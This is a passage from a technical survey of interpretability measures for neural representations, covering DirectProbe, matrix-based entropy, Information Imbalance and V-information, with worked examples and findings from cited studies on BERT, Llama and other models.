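$$V_\varepsilon = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H} : \text{training error of } h \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier under consideration, whether its boundaries are straight or curved. Zhou and Srikumar argue that a larger version space makes a task easier to learn from a representation, because more classifiers will do. Studying the whole set also avoids depending on one training run. The largest swing they saw between runs, about 8 points, came from a perceptron with two hidden layers, whereas linear probes varied by at most 0.66 points on any model.

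Nobody can list every classifier in the version space. DirectProbe approximates it by grouping the training vectors into regions that any fitting classifier must keep apart:

1. Treat each labelled vector as its own cluster.
2. Merge the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest.
3. Check whether the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest convex region that contains all its vectors) overlaps the hull of any cluster with a different label. If it does, undo the merge and rule out that pair.
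4. Repeat until no merges are left to try.

The overlap check in step 3 is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For clusters $C$ and $C'$, the program looks for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
w\cdot r + b &\ge 1 && \text{for every } r \text{ in } C, \\
w\cdot r + b &\le -1 && \text{for every } r \text{ in } C'.
\end{aligned}
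$$

A flat boundary can run between two clusters only if their convex hulls do not overlap. If each part of speech forms a single cluster, a flat boundary can separate any two parts of speech. If there are more clusters than parts of speech, the vectors for at least one part of speech lie in several regions, with other parts of speech in between.

### What the clusters and distances show

With 17 part-of-speech tags, DirectProbe found 17 clusters in BERT-base, BERT-large, ELMo and RoBERTa-base, but 1,487 in RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook retrained on more data. Zhou and Srikumar checked this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that picks the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The classifier fitted the training data perfectly for the first four models and with 99.97% accuracy for RoBERTa-large.

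The training set has 16,860 tokens, so the SVM misclassified only about five. A few badly placed tokens can apparently prevent many merges, which makes the number of clusters a poor measure of how close the tags are to being separable. It is also a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. The best classifier reached 94.25% on RoBERTa-large, compared with 89.54% on BERT-large, which had the ideal 17 clusters.

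The distances between clusters are more informative. Zhou and Srikumar took the smallest distance between any two clusters with different labels. Across the 12 layers of BERT-base, this distance and the accuracy of the best classifier both rose and then fell. Both also increased when they fine-tuned BERT-base, that is, trained it further on the task itself:

| Task | Smallest distance, before → after | Best accuracy (%), before → after |
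|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 0.78 → 4.23 | 77.51 → 81.62 |
| Function of a preposition | 0.33 → 2.69 | 86.13 → 88.40 |
| Part of speech | 0.30 → 0.77 | 93.59 → 95.95 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.42 → 4.73 | 86.85 → 90.03 |
| Dependency label | 0.35 → 1.08 | 91.52 → 94.82 |

The distances cannot be compared between tasks. Before fine-tuning, the preposition roles had the largest distance but the lowest accuracy. The distances also depend on scale, since doubling every vector doubles every distance but leaves the labels equally separable. So some of the increase after fine-tuning could come from longer vectors.

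Distances also predicted which labels a classifier would confuse. Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of distances into three equal intervals and found that at least 93% of errors on every task involved pairs of labels in the lowest interval. This is less impressive for part of speech, where 102 of the 136 pairs were in that interval. For relations between nouns, however, the interval contained 20 of the 45 pairs, and these accounted for 93% of the errors.

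Assigning each test vector to its nearest cluster gives a rough forecast of the best classifier's accuracy. For ELMo, the forecast was 94.93% on part of speech, and the best classifier reached 95.08%. On relations between nouns, the forecast was 78.06%, and the best classifier reached 83.47%. ELMo ranked third of the five models on that task by the forecast, but last by the best classifier's accuracy.

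### Does DirectProbe avoid classifiers?

DirectProbe, which Zhou and Srikumar present as a way to study representations without training classifiers, is built from linear classifiers. Each check for overlap between clusters uses a linear program to search for a linear classifier that makes no errors. To measure the distance between two clusters, they train a linear SVM and double its margin, and they find a test vector's nearest cluster the same way. DirectProbe never fits a single predictor for all the tags, so it relies less on probes than standard probing does, but it is not probe-free. Its main advantage is that a linear program has a definite answer, which does not depend on random starting weights or on when training stops.

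The overlap check also uses only training data, and a linear classifier can fit a small training set whatever the labels are. Take $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Give each vector $r_i$ an arbitrary label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and require

$$w\cdot r_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,d+1.$$

These are $d+1$ independent equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ coordinates of $w$ and the number $b$, so they always have a solution. With BERT-base's 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can therefore separate any 769 such vectors, even if their labels are random. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that with $2(d+1)$ vectors, a flat boundary can separate exactly half of all possible labellings.

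For BERT-base, the table compares this halfway point with the number of training vectors for an average pair of labels. The last two tasks join the vectors of two words, which doubles the number of dimensions.

| Task | Training examples | Labels | Vectors per average pair of labels | Halfway point for random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 4,282 | 46 | 186 | 1,538 |
| Function of a preposition | 4,282 | 40 | 214 | 1,538 |
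| Part of speech | 16,860 | 17 | 1,984 | 1,538 |
| Relation between two nouns | 8,000 | 10 | 1,600 | 3,074 |
| Dependency label | 42,081 | 47 | 1,791 | 3,074 |

Part of speech is the only task where an average pair of labels has enough vectors for separability to be informative. On the other four tasks, an average pair would nearly always be separable even if the labels were random, although very common labels are a harder test. Rerunning DirectProbe with shuffled labels would show how many clusters to expect by chance.

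### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy needs no labels. Suppose the rows of a matrix $Z$ are $N$ vectors, for example one for each token in a prompt.

1. Compute the similarity matrix $K = ZZ^\top$, whose entries are the dot products of every pair of vectors.
2. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$. Each one measures how far the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
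3. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$.
4. Compute the entropy $S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$.

Take two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 0.8:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so their shares of the total are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit if the vectors were perpendicular and 0 if they were identical. The formula is Shannon's, but the shares are not probabilities of any label or input. Soft entropy, by contrast, compares the directions of vectors that have different labels.

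A related measure, *effective rank*, uses singular values, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues. Here the singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective rank of 1.75, which means the vectors occupy about 1.75 directions. Raising 2 to the power of the matrix-based entropy gives only 1.38.

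*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that effective rank is never the larger of the two numbers. The example above is a counterexample. Effective rank is in fact never the smaller, because squaring makes unequal shares more unequal. The proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to 1, which happens only if all but one of them are zero. The paper's experiments do not depend on the theorem.

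### Middle layers and downstream tasks

Skean and colleagues tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 percentage points. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gives these average scores in per cent:

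| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B, a language model adapted to represent texts | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Pythia 410M, a decoder-only transformer | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Mamba 130M, a model without attention | 46.9 | 50.9 |

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores would produce some gap by chance, but chance would not explain why the best layer tends to be near the middle of the network. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models got their best results on the 32 tasks between 25% and 75% of the way through the network.

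In Pythia, entropy across a prompt's tokens dropped sharply in the middle layers, and layers with lower entropy tended to do better on the tasks. In Llama3-8B, Skean and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. They suggest that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail. BERT showed no such drop. Of five image models, only the one trained to predict the next patch of an image showed it, so Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to training on predicting what comes next.

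### How one long vector lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the drop to the first token of the prompt, usually a special marker for the start of the text. In the middle layers, its vector can become thousands of times longer than the others. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. If the first vector becomes 100 times longer, its eigenvalue grows to 10,000 while the other 99 stay at 1, and the entropy falls to 0.14 bits. The other 99 vectors have not changed, and a probe would work on them as well as before. Effective rank is less sensitive, falling from 100 to about 20.

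More generally, let $M$ be the squared length of the first vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue has a share of at least

$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. When $M$ is much larger than $R$, this share is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0.

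They tested this explanation in Llama3-8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token's vector. The vector then never became more than about twice as long as the others, and the normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

If every prompt to a decoder-only model starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is always the same and carries no information about the text. The drop in entropy therefore comes mostly from a constant vector getting longer. The other vectors may well become more useful at the same depths, but the entropy does not measure that.

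Preprocessing also changes the result. Scaling every vector to length 1 would, on its own, remove the effect of one long vector. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, subtracts the average vector before scaling. If one vector is long enough, it dominates the average, and subtracting it leaves the others pointing in nearly the same direction, so the entropy would stay low even after scaling.

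### Spread is not information about a property

When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens in ordinary prompts with random ones, the entropy rose, especially in the early layers, so high entropy can come from meaningless text. Repeating tokens lowered the entropy in the middle layers.

Whether higher entropy goes with better or worse performance varies between models. Lower entropy accompanied better results in Pythia and Llama3-8B, but Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, found the opposite tendency in 260 image models. Higher effective rank went with higher linear classifier accuracy, though the correlations on six datasets were only 0.09 to 0.46. They point out that effective rank counts every direction in which the vectors vary widely, including those that do not help distinguish classes.

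Effective rank is also a weak guide to choosing a layer. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared ways of picking a layer without labels, using 383 tests of encoder models such as BERT. Picking the best layer every time would have gained 3.00 percentage points over using the last layer. Picking the layer with the highest effective rank gained 0.45 points, and an index combining effective rank with other geometric measures and a preference for later layers gained 1.20 points. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) looks for layers with high matrix-based entropy, but only in the second half of the network, because entropy in Llama-3.1-8B is also high in the first layer.

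Shuffling the part-of-speech tags reduces the information that the vectors carry about them to zero. This loss does not show up in the entropy or effective rank of the matrix $K$, because shuffling the tags leaves $K$ unchanged.

### Information Imbalance

Information Imbalance compares two representations, $A$ and $B$, of the same $N$ items. For each item $i$, find its nearest neighbour in $A$, then rank all the other items by their distance from $i$ in $B$. Let $r_i$ be the rank of that neighbour, with 1 for the closest. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) gives the definition as

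$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

If nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest neighbours in $B$, the result is close to 0. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the result is about 1.

The two directions can give different values. Let $A$ be the latitude and longitude of a set of cities, and $B$ their latitude alone. Cities that are close on the map have similar latitudes, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is small, but cities with similar latitudes may be on different continents, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is much larger. If both values are low, each representation largely predicts the neighbours in the other.

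In *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to English sentences from books and their Spanish translations. They ran each sentence and its translation separately through DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and through the much smaller Llama3.1-8b. To represent a sentence, they joined the vectors of its last 20 tokens (about 150,000 numbers in DeepSeek-V3) and kept only the sign of each number.

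In DeepSeek-V3, the imbalance from English to Spanish fell to about 0.2 between roughly 40% and 90% of the way through the network. An imbalance of 0.2 corresponds to an average rank of 200 among 2,000 sentences. In Llama3.1-8b, the imbalance fell to about 0.3, over a narrower range of layers. For German and Hungarian, it only fell to 0.5, even in DeepSeek-V3. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the translations, the imbalance was close to 1 in every layer, as it should be for unrelated sentences.

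To interpret these values, they simulated vectors of 100,000 independent random numbers and compared each full vector with a part of it. The imbalance was 0.2 when the part contained about 20% of the numbers, and 0.3 when it contained about 15%. The coordinates of real representations are not independent, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The amount of text also affects the imbalance. For sentences of 100 to 200 tokens, joining the last 50 or so vectors lowered the imbalance in DeepSeek-V3 to about 0.05. Averaging the last 20 vectors instead of joining them also lowered it, most in the first and last layers. Acevedo and colleagues say this is because averaging removes information about word position. Discarding information that differs between two representations can therefore lower the imbalance.

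They argue that whatever the two languages share must be meaning. But translations also share proper names, numbers and approximate length. Shuffling cannot rule out these explanations, because it separates matching names and lengths along with matching meanings.

More carefully chosen pairs can narrow the possibilities. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares sentences with their paraphrases and with "syntax twins", different sentences with the same grammatical structure. A low imbalance between syntax twins points to grammar rather than meaning, but it does not show whether the shared structure includes tense, the number of the subject or only word order.

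Matrix-based entropy and Information Imbalance do not use labels, so their values are the same whether a researcher is studying tense or part of speech. They can measure how widely vectors spread or how much structure two sets of vectors share, but they cannot identify a property that the vectors contain. To do that, a researcher needs labels and must choose which methods of predicting them from the vectors to allow.

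## V-information: what a limited reader can extract

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) motivates V-information with the example of encrypted messages. An intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary eavesdropper can learn nothing from it. V-information replaces the reader with unlimited computing power with one who can use only certain predictors.

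### The definition

A *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of predictors. Each predictor $f$ accepts either a representation $r$ or an empty input, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every label. The *V-entropy* of the property is the lowest average loss that the family can reach without the representation, and the *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest it can reach with it:

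$$
\begin{aligned}
H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) &= \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right], \\
H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) &= \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol "inf" stands for the value that the best predictors approach, even if none of them reaches it. *V-information* is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

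The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*, which means that the reader may always ignore the representation. If any predictor in the family returns a distribution $P$ for some input, the family must contain a predictor that returns $P$ for every input, including the empty one. Linear probes meet this condition because one can set the weights to zero and choose the constants to produce $P$.

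Without this condition, V-information could be negative. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common and the family has only one predictor. It gives each label 50% when the input is empty, but must give "noun" 90% when one coordinate of the representation is positive and 10% when it is negative. If that coordinate has nothing to do with part of speech, the loss is 1 bit without the representation and 1.74 bits with it, so the V-information would be −0.74 bits.

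The condition ensures that V-information is never negative. For any predictor $f$ in the family, let $P$ be what it returns for the empty input. The family also contains a predictor $f'$ that returns $P$ for every representation, so $f'$ has the same loss with the representation as $f$ has without it. The reader can therefore do at least as well with the representation as without, which means $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) \le H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$. A similar argument shows that V-information is zero when $R$ and $Y$ are independent. The loss of any predictor is then an average of the losses of constant predictions, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best of these, which the reader could already make with no input.

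Adding predictors to a family can lower its V-entropies but never raise them, because the infimum is then taken over a larger set. This property is called monotonicity. It does not extend to V-information, the difference between two V-entropies, which can rise or fall if the larger family also predicts better without the representation.

### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the best predictor returns the true conditional probabilities and has no excess loss. The V-entropies then equal the ordinary entropies, and V-information equals mutual information.

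Another special case covers properties that are numbers instead of labels, such as the depth of a word in a syntax tree. Let each predictor return a normal distribution whose mean is an affine function of the representation and whose variance is fixed at 1/2 in each of the target's $k$ dimensions. The loss in nats is then a squared error plus a constant:

$$-\ln f[r](y) = \lVert y - (Wr+b) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}\ln \pi .$$

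Without the representation, the best prediction is the average target, and the squared error is the target's total variance. With the representation, the best prediction comes from least-squares regression. The constants cancel, and V-information is the variance that the regression explains:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = R^2 \cdot \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(Y).$$

Here $R^2$ is the coefficient of determination, the share of the variance explained, and the trace is the sum of the variances of the target's dimensions. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which studies whether text helps to forecast time series, omits the trace and reports $R^2$ from ridge regression as the V-information.

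The factor matters because the unnormalised version depends on units. Suppose a representation and a target are single Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a mutual information of 0.14 nats. If the target has a variance of 1, the V-information is 0.25 nats, and multiplying the target by ten raises it to 25 nats. Both values exceed the mutual information because the reader always uses a variance of 1/2, whatever the data look like. This makes its predictions without the representation needlessly bad, so the improvement looks too large.

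This cannot happen if the family can reproduce the true label frequencies, as a linear probe with a softmax can. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ then equals $H(Y)$, so V-information never exceeds mutual information, and adding predictors to the family cannot lower V-information.

### How computation creates V-information

Xu and colleagues use RSA, a standard encryption method, to show that processing can increase V-information. For a given key, each plain text has exactly one encrypted version, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But if $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information about the label, and decrypting it raises that amount.

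The two-sign example from the first section shows the same effect with exact numbers. Call the two signs, which are fair bits, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, coded as $s = -r_1r_2$, which is +1 when they differ. A linear probe computes a score $z = ar_1 + br_2 + c$ and gives the true label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-sz})$. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\left(1+e^{-sz}\right)\right] \ge \log_2\left(1+e^{-\mathbb{E}[sz]}\right) = \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

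The average of $sz$ is zero because it equals $-(a\,\mathbb{E}[r_2] + b\,\mathbb{E}[r_1] + c\,\mathbb{E}[r_1r_2])$, and all three expectations are zero. Therefore, no linear probe can beat guessing, and the linear V-information is 0 bits.

Suppose the next layer keeps both bits and adds their product as a third coordinate. A probe that gives this coordinate a weight of $-w$ and ignores the others has a loss of $\log_2(1+e^{-w})$. The loss is 0.01 bits at $w = 5$ and approaches zero as $w$ grows, so the linear V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, and so is the V-information for a reader who can multiply coordinates.

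Xu and colleagues say such cases violate the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that they do not, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and V-information does not always obey it.

V-information does obey a weaker version of the data processing inequality. If applying an operation and then any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ always amounts to another predictor in $\mathcal{V}$, the operation cannot raise the V-information, because the reader could already have done it unaided. For linear probes, this covers every affine map, including rotating the vectors or stretching them along some direction. If the map is invertible, the linear V-information stays the same, whereas DirectProbe's distances and matrix-based entropy can change. A network can therefore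 make a property easier for a linear probe to read only through its non-linear operations or by bringing in information from other tokens. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) relies on a related condition when comparing networks. If chaining two functions in $\mathcal{V}$ always gives another function in $\mathcal{V}$, then representations that $\mathcal{V}$ can translate into each other without loss are functionally similar on any task computed from the input.

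*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that one could represent each sentence by a unique whole number. By the equal-information argument, this number and BERT's vectors for the sentence have the same mutual information with any property, but a linear probe could predict very little from the number.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. Their reader was a PixelCNN++, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, which they used to predict one frame of a video from another. They estimated the V-information between pairs of frames and linked the frames into the tree with the highest total. When the digits moved partly at random, the tree recovered the order of all the frames. When the digits followed a fixed rule, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not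 reveal the order. V-information still revealed it for frames less than nine steps apart.

### Why direction matters

Unlike mutual information, V-information is not symmetric. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe extracts 0 bits about $Y$ from the two bits. The reverse task is to predict the pair of bits from $Y$. The four pairs are equally likely, so the V-entropy is 2 bits. A linear probe that sees $Y$ can give a probability of nearly 1/2 to each of the two pairs consistent with it, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The linear V-information from $Y$ to the pair is therefore 1 bit. Both probes are linear, but the two directions need different predictors because one outputs a label and the other a pair.

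Modern cryptography assumes much larger asymmetries, because it relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Xu and colleagues used the asymmetry to infer which genes regulate which in simulated data from 20 genes. They identified these relationships better with V-information, using cubic polynomials as predictors, than with several estimators of mutual information, including KSG.

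### Estimating V-information from a sample

McAllester and Stratos showed that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a realistic sample. V-information escapes this limit because the definition already rules out relationships that the family cannot express. Xu and colleagues replace each expectation with an average over $N$ examples, choose the predictors that do best on those examples, and call the result $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$. If every log-probability (or log-density) lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

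$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit noise. To compute it, we assign +1 or −1 to each example at random, find the predictor whose log-probabilities best match these signs, and average the quality of the match over many random assignments. A family that can match any pattern of signs can also fit accidents of the sample.

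The proof bounds the largest gap, over all predictors in the family, between average loss on the sample and true average loss. Replacing one example changes this gap by at most $2B/N$, so the gap is rarely far from its expected value, which is at most $2\mathfrak{R}_N$. V-information is a difference of two V-entropies, so the bounds on the expected gap and on the deviation from it both double.

For linear predictors, Xu and colleagues work out the bound explicitly. Each predictor returns a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of $Wr+b$, where the matrix $(W,b)$ has a norm of at most 1. If the representations have a length of at most $k_R$ and the targets a length of at most $k_Y$, the error is at most

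$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{4N}}\left(1 + 4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right), \qquad M = (k_R+k_Y)^2 + \ln 2\pi .$$

Set both lengths to 1, $N$ to 10,000 and $\delta$ to 0.05. Then $M$ is 5.84, and

$$\frac{5.84}{200}\,(1 + 4 \times 2.45) \approx 0.315 \text{ nats},$$

with probability at least 90%. (Putting the paper's own intermediate bounds into the theorem gives 0.40, but for a target that is a single number, a tighter bound on the loss brings the figure back below 0.315.)

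This guarantee is weak. With a variance of 1, V-information is half the variance explained, so it cannot exceed 0.5 nats for targets of length 1. Reducing the error bound to 0.05 nats would take about 400,000 examples. Estimates can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, about 100 samples were enough to recover a tree of dependencies between 10-dimensional variables, even though the predictors had the wrong form for the data.

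The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. To see why, take a single-number target and ask how well a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1 can match random signs $\sigma_i$. The best it can do is point along $\sum_i \sigma_i r_i$, and the average squared length of that sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i r_i \right\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^N \lVert r_i \rVert^2 \le N,$$

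because the products of different signs average to zero. The match per example is therefore at most about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples, whether the vectors have 10 coordinates or 10,000. A linear probe with unlimited weights has no such protection, since it can fit any labels once the vectors have enough dimensions.

But the limit on the weights can exclude the predictors one cares about. Suppose a vector has 768 independent coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the property is the first of them. The vector's length is $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Scaling it to length 1 shrinks each coordinate to 0.036, so a weight of at most 1 can predict only ±0.036 for a target of ±1. The V-information falls to 0.035 nats, whereas a probe with unlimited weights would get the full 0.5. Leaving the vectors at their original length restores the 0.5 nats but raises the error bound to about 45 nats, because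 the bound grows with the vectors' length, which grows with the dimension.

Probing experiments rarely use this theorem and rely on the probe's loss on held-out examples instead. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, split that loss into four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{test loss} = {} & H(Y \mid R) + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid R)}_{\text{limits of the family}} \\
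& + \underbrace{H_q(Y \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)}_{\text{imperfect training}} + \text{sampling error}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Every term after the first is error in an estimate of mutual information, but only the last two are error in an estimate of V-information, because V-information is defined by what the family can extract. Training error should be small for simple families, but it could dominate for a family as large as BERT itself.

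### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average, so one can also look at the examples behind it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the *pointwise V-information* of an example as

$$\mathrm{PVI}(r \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[r](y),$$

where $g$ is the best predictor without the input and $g'$ the best with it. Averaged over all examples, PVI gives the V-information.

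In the example from the first section, nouns and verbs are equally common and the sign of $R$ points to the right label 90% of the time. The best predictor therefore gives that label a probability of 90%. A token that fits the pattern has a PVI of $1 + \log_2 0.9 = 0.85$ bits, and one that breaks it has $1 + \log_2 0.1 = -2.32$ bits. The average is 0.53 bits, as before. A negative PVI means that the true label gets a lower probability with the input than without it. The prediction can still be right, for instance if the input lowers the probability of the true label from 90% to 60%.

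Ethayarajh and colleagues apply V-information to whole datasets, with the text as the input. They fine-tune a model such as BERT once on the texts and once on empty strings with the same labels. They then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the labels of held-out examples, which gives each example a score called pointwise V-information (PVI). On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, the lowest scores helped to find labelling mistakes. For example, "Cynthia chewed." is labelled ungrammatical and has a PVI of −3.51 bits, and they think the label may be wrong.

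The scores for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, were stable, with correlations above 0.85 between training runs of BERT and above 0.80 between different models. On CoLA, which contains less usable information, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65. A low score for a single sentence may therefore depend as much on the model as on the sentence.

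Averaging PVI over part of a dataset does not give the V-information of that part, because the predictors were optimised for the whole dataset. For instance, if every example in the part has the same label, its V-information is zero, although its average PVI may be high.

The log-loss also reacts to overfitting sooner than accuracy does. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, the estimated V-information on test data was lowest at the end, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had become less certain of the right labels but still mostly chose them.

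For very large models, nobody can verify that training has found the best predictor. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict from an Etsy product listing whether an AI agent would select the product. They found that listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more usable information about this decision than earlier ones. They state that their method has to assume that training found the best predictor.

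### Does the choice of family decide the result?

The main objection to V-information is that it is probing under another name. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point. Choosing a type of probe means choosing $\mathcal{V}$, and training the probe is a search for the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$. The label entropy minus the test loss then estimates the V-information, so the estimate depends on how well the probe is trained, as any probe's score does.

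Changing the family can also reverse which of two layers has more V-information. Suppose one layer holds the two bits from the exclusive-or example, and another holds a single number whose sign matches $Y$ 90% of the time. Linear V-information is 0 bits for the first layer and 0.53 for the second. Adding products of coordinates to the family raises the first to 1 bit and leaves the second at 0.53.

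Reversals occur in real networks too. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied how the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represents spatial relations such as "on" and "beneath". They trained probes to identify the relation in a caption, then replaced the relation and checked whether the probes' answers changed to the new relation. The scores below are the share of correct answers minus the share expected from guessing, so they are not in bits.

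| Layer | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 11 | 0.049 | 0.061 |
| 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

Layer 2 is the best layer for the MLP and the second worst for the linear probe. This difference is large, though small differences are unreliable with only 242 test captions. Garg and Shani also ran both probes on plain word counts, where the MLP scored 0.218 and the linear probe 0.359. An MLP of that size can compute anything the linear probe can, so its lower score must come from training.

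For an even more restricted reader, BERT's vectors can be less useful than vectors made without a network. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) limited the complexity of linear probes, for example through the rank of their weight matrix. With the simplest probes, one-hot vectors and even random vectors almost always beat BERT's at predicting parts of speech and dependency labels. Word identity is the most useful clue for these tasks, and a one-hot vector provides it directly.

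The ranking of representations does not always depend on the family. *GENEB* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on 11 models of DNA sequences and 13 tasks, and the ranking of the models barely changed. On average, the MLP raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) by only 0.011. A paper that compares layers or models should report whether its ranking changes with the probe, a check that takes little work and that Belinkov also discusses.

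Hewitt and colleagues reply that $\mathcal{V}$ is a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. On this view, when two families rank layers differently, neither ranking is wrong, because they rest on different hypotheses. They recommend choosing the family for reasons outside the theory of V-information, and they consider the measure most useful for finding surprisingly simple relationships between representations and complex properties. A high score is more informative with a small family, because fewer ways of encoding the property would produce it.

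*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* is a recent paper that uses a family in this way to study a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can decode the state of the board from the network's vectors. The paper replaces these probes with a more restricted one, built from a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that combines them. The linear probes can be recovered from this restricted probe, which supports the more specific hypothesis that the network composes its representation of the board from squares and colours.

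The reply convincingly explains what a score means, but training error can still affect the score, and a low score for one family does not show that the information is absent. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three datasets, networks from other families usually extracted more of the attribute than networks from the family used in training.

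### Taking the family from the network itself

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes a less arbitrary way to choose $\mathcal{V}$. If we want to measure how much information a network component could extract from its input, the probe should have exactly the same form as that component. A linear probe with a softmax therefore suits the last layer of a network that ends in a linear map and a softmax, but not necessarily earlier layers.

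The paper applies the principle to syntax trees, which link each word to the word that governs it. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that look at several tokens at once, so the probe is an attention head with new weights. For each pair of words, it computes

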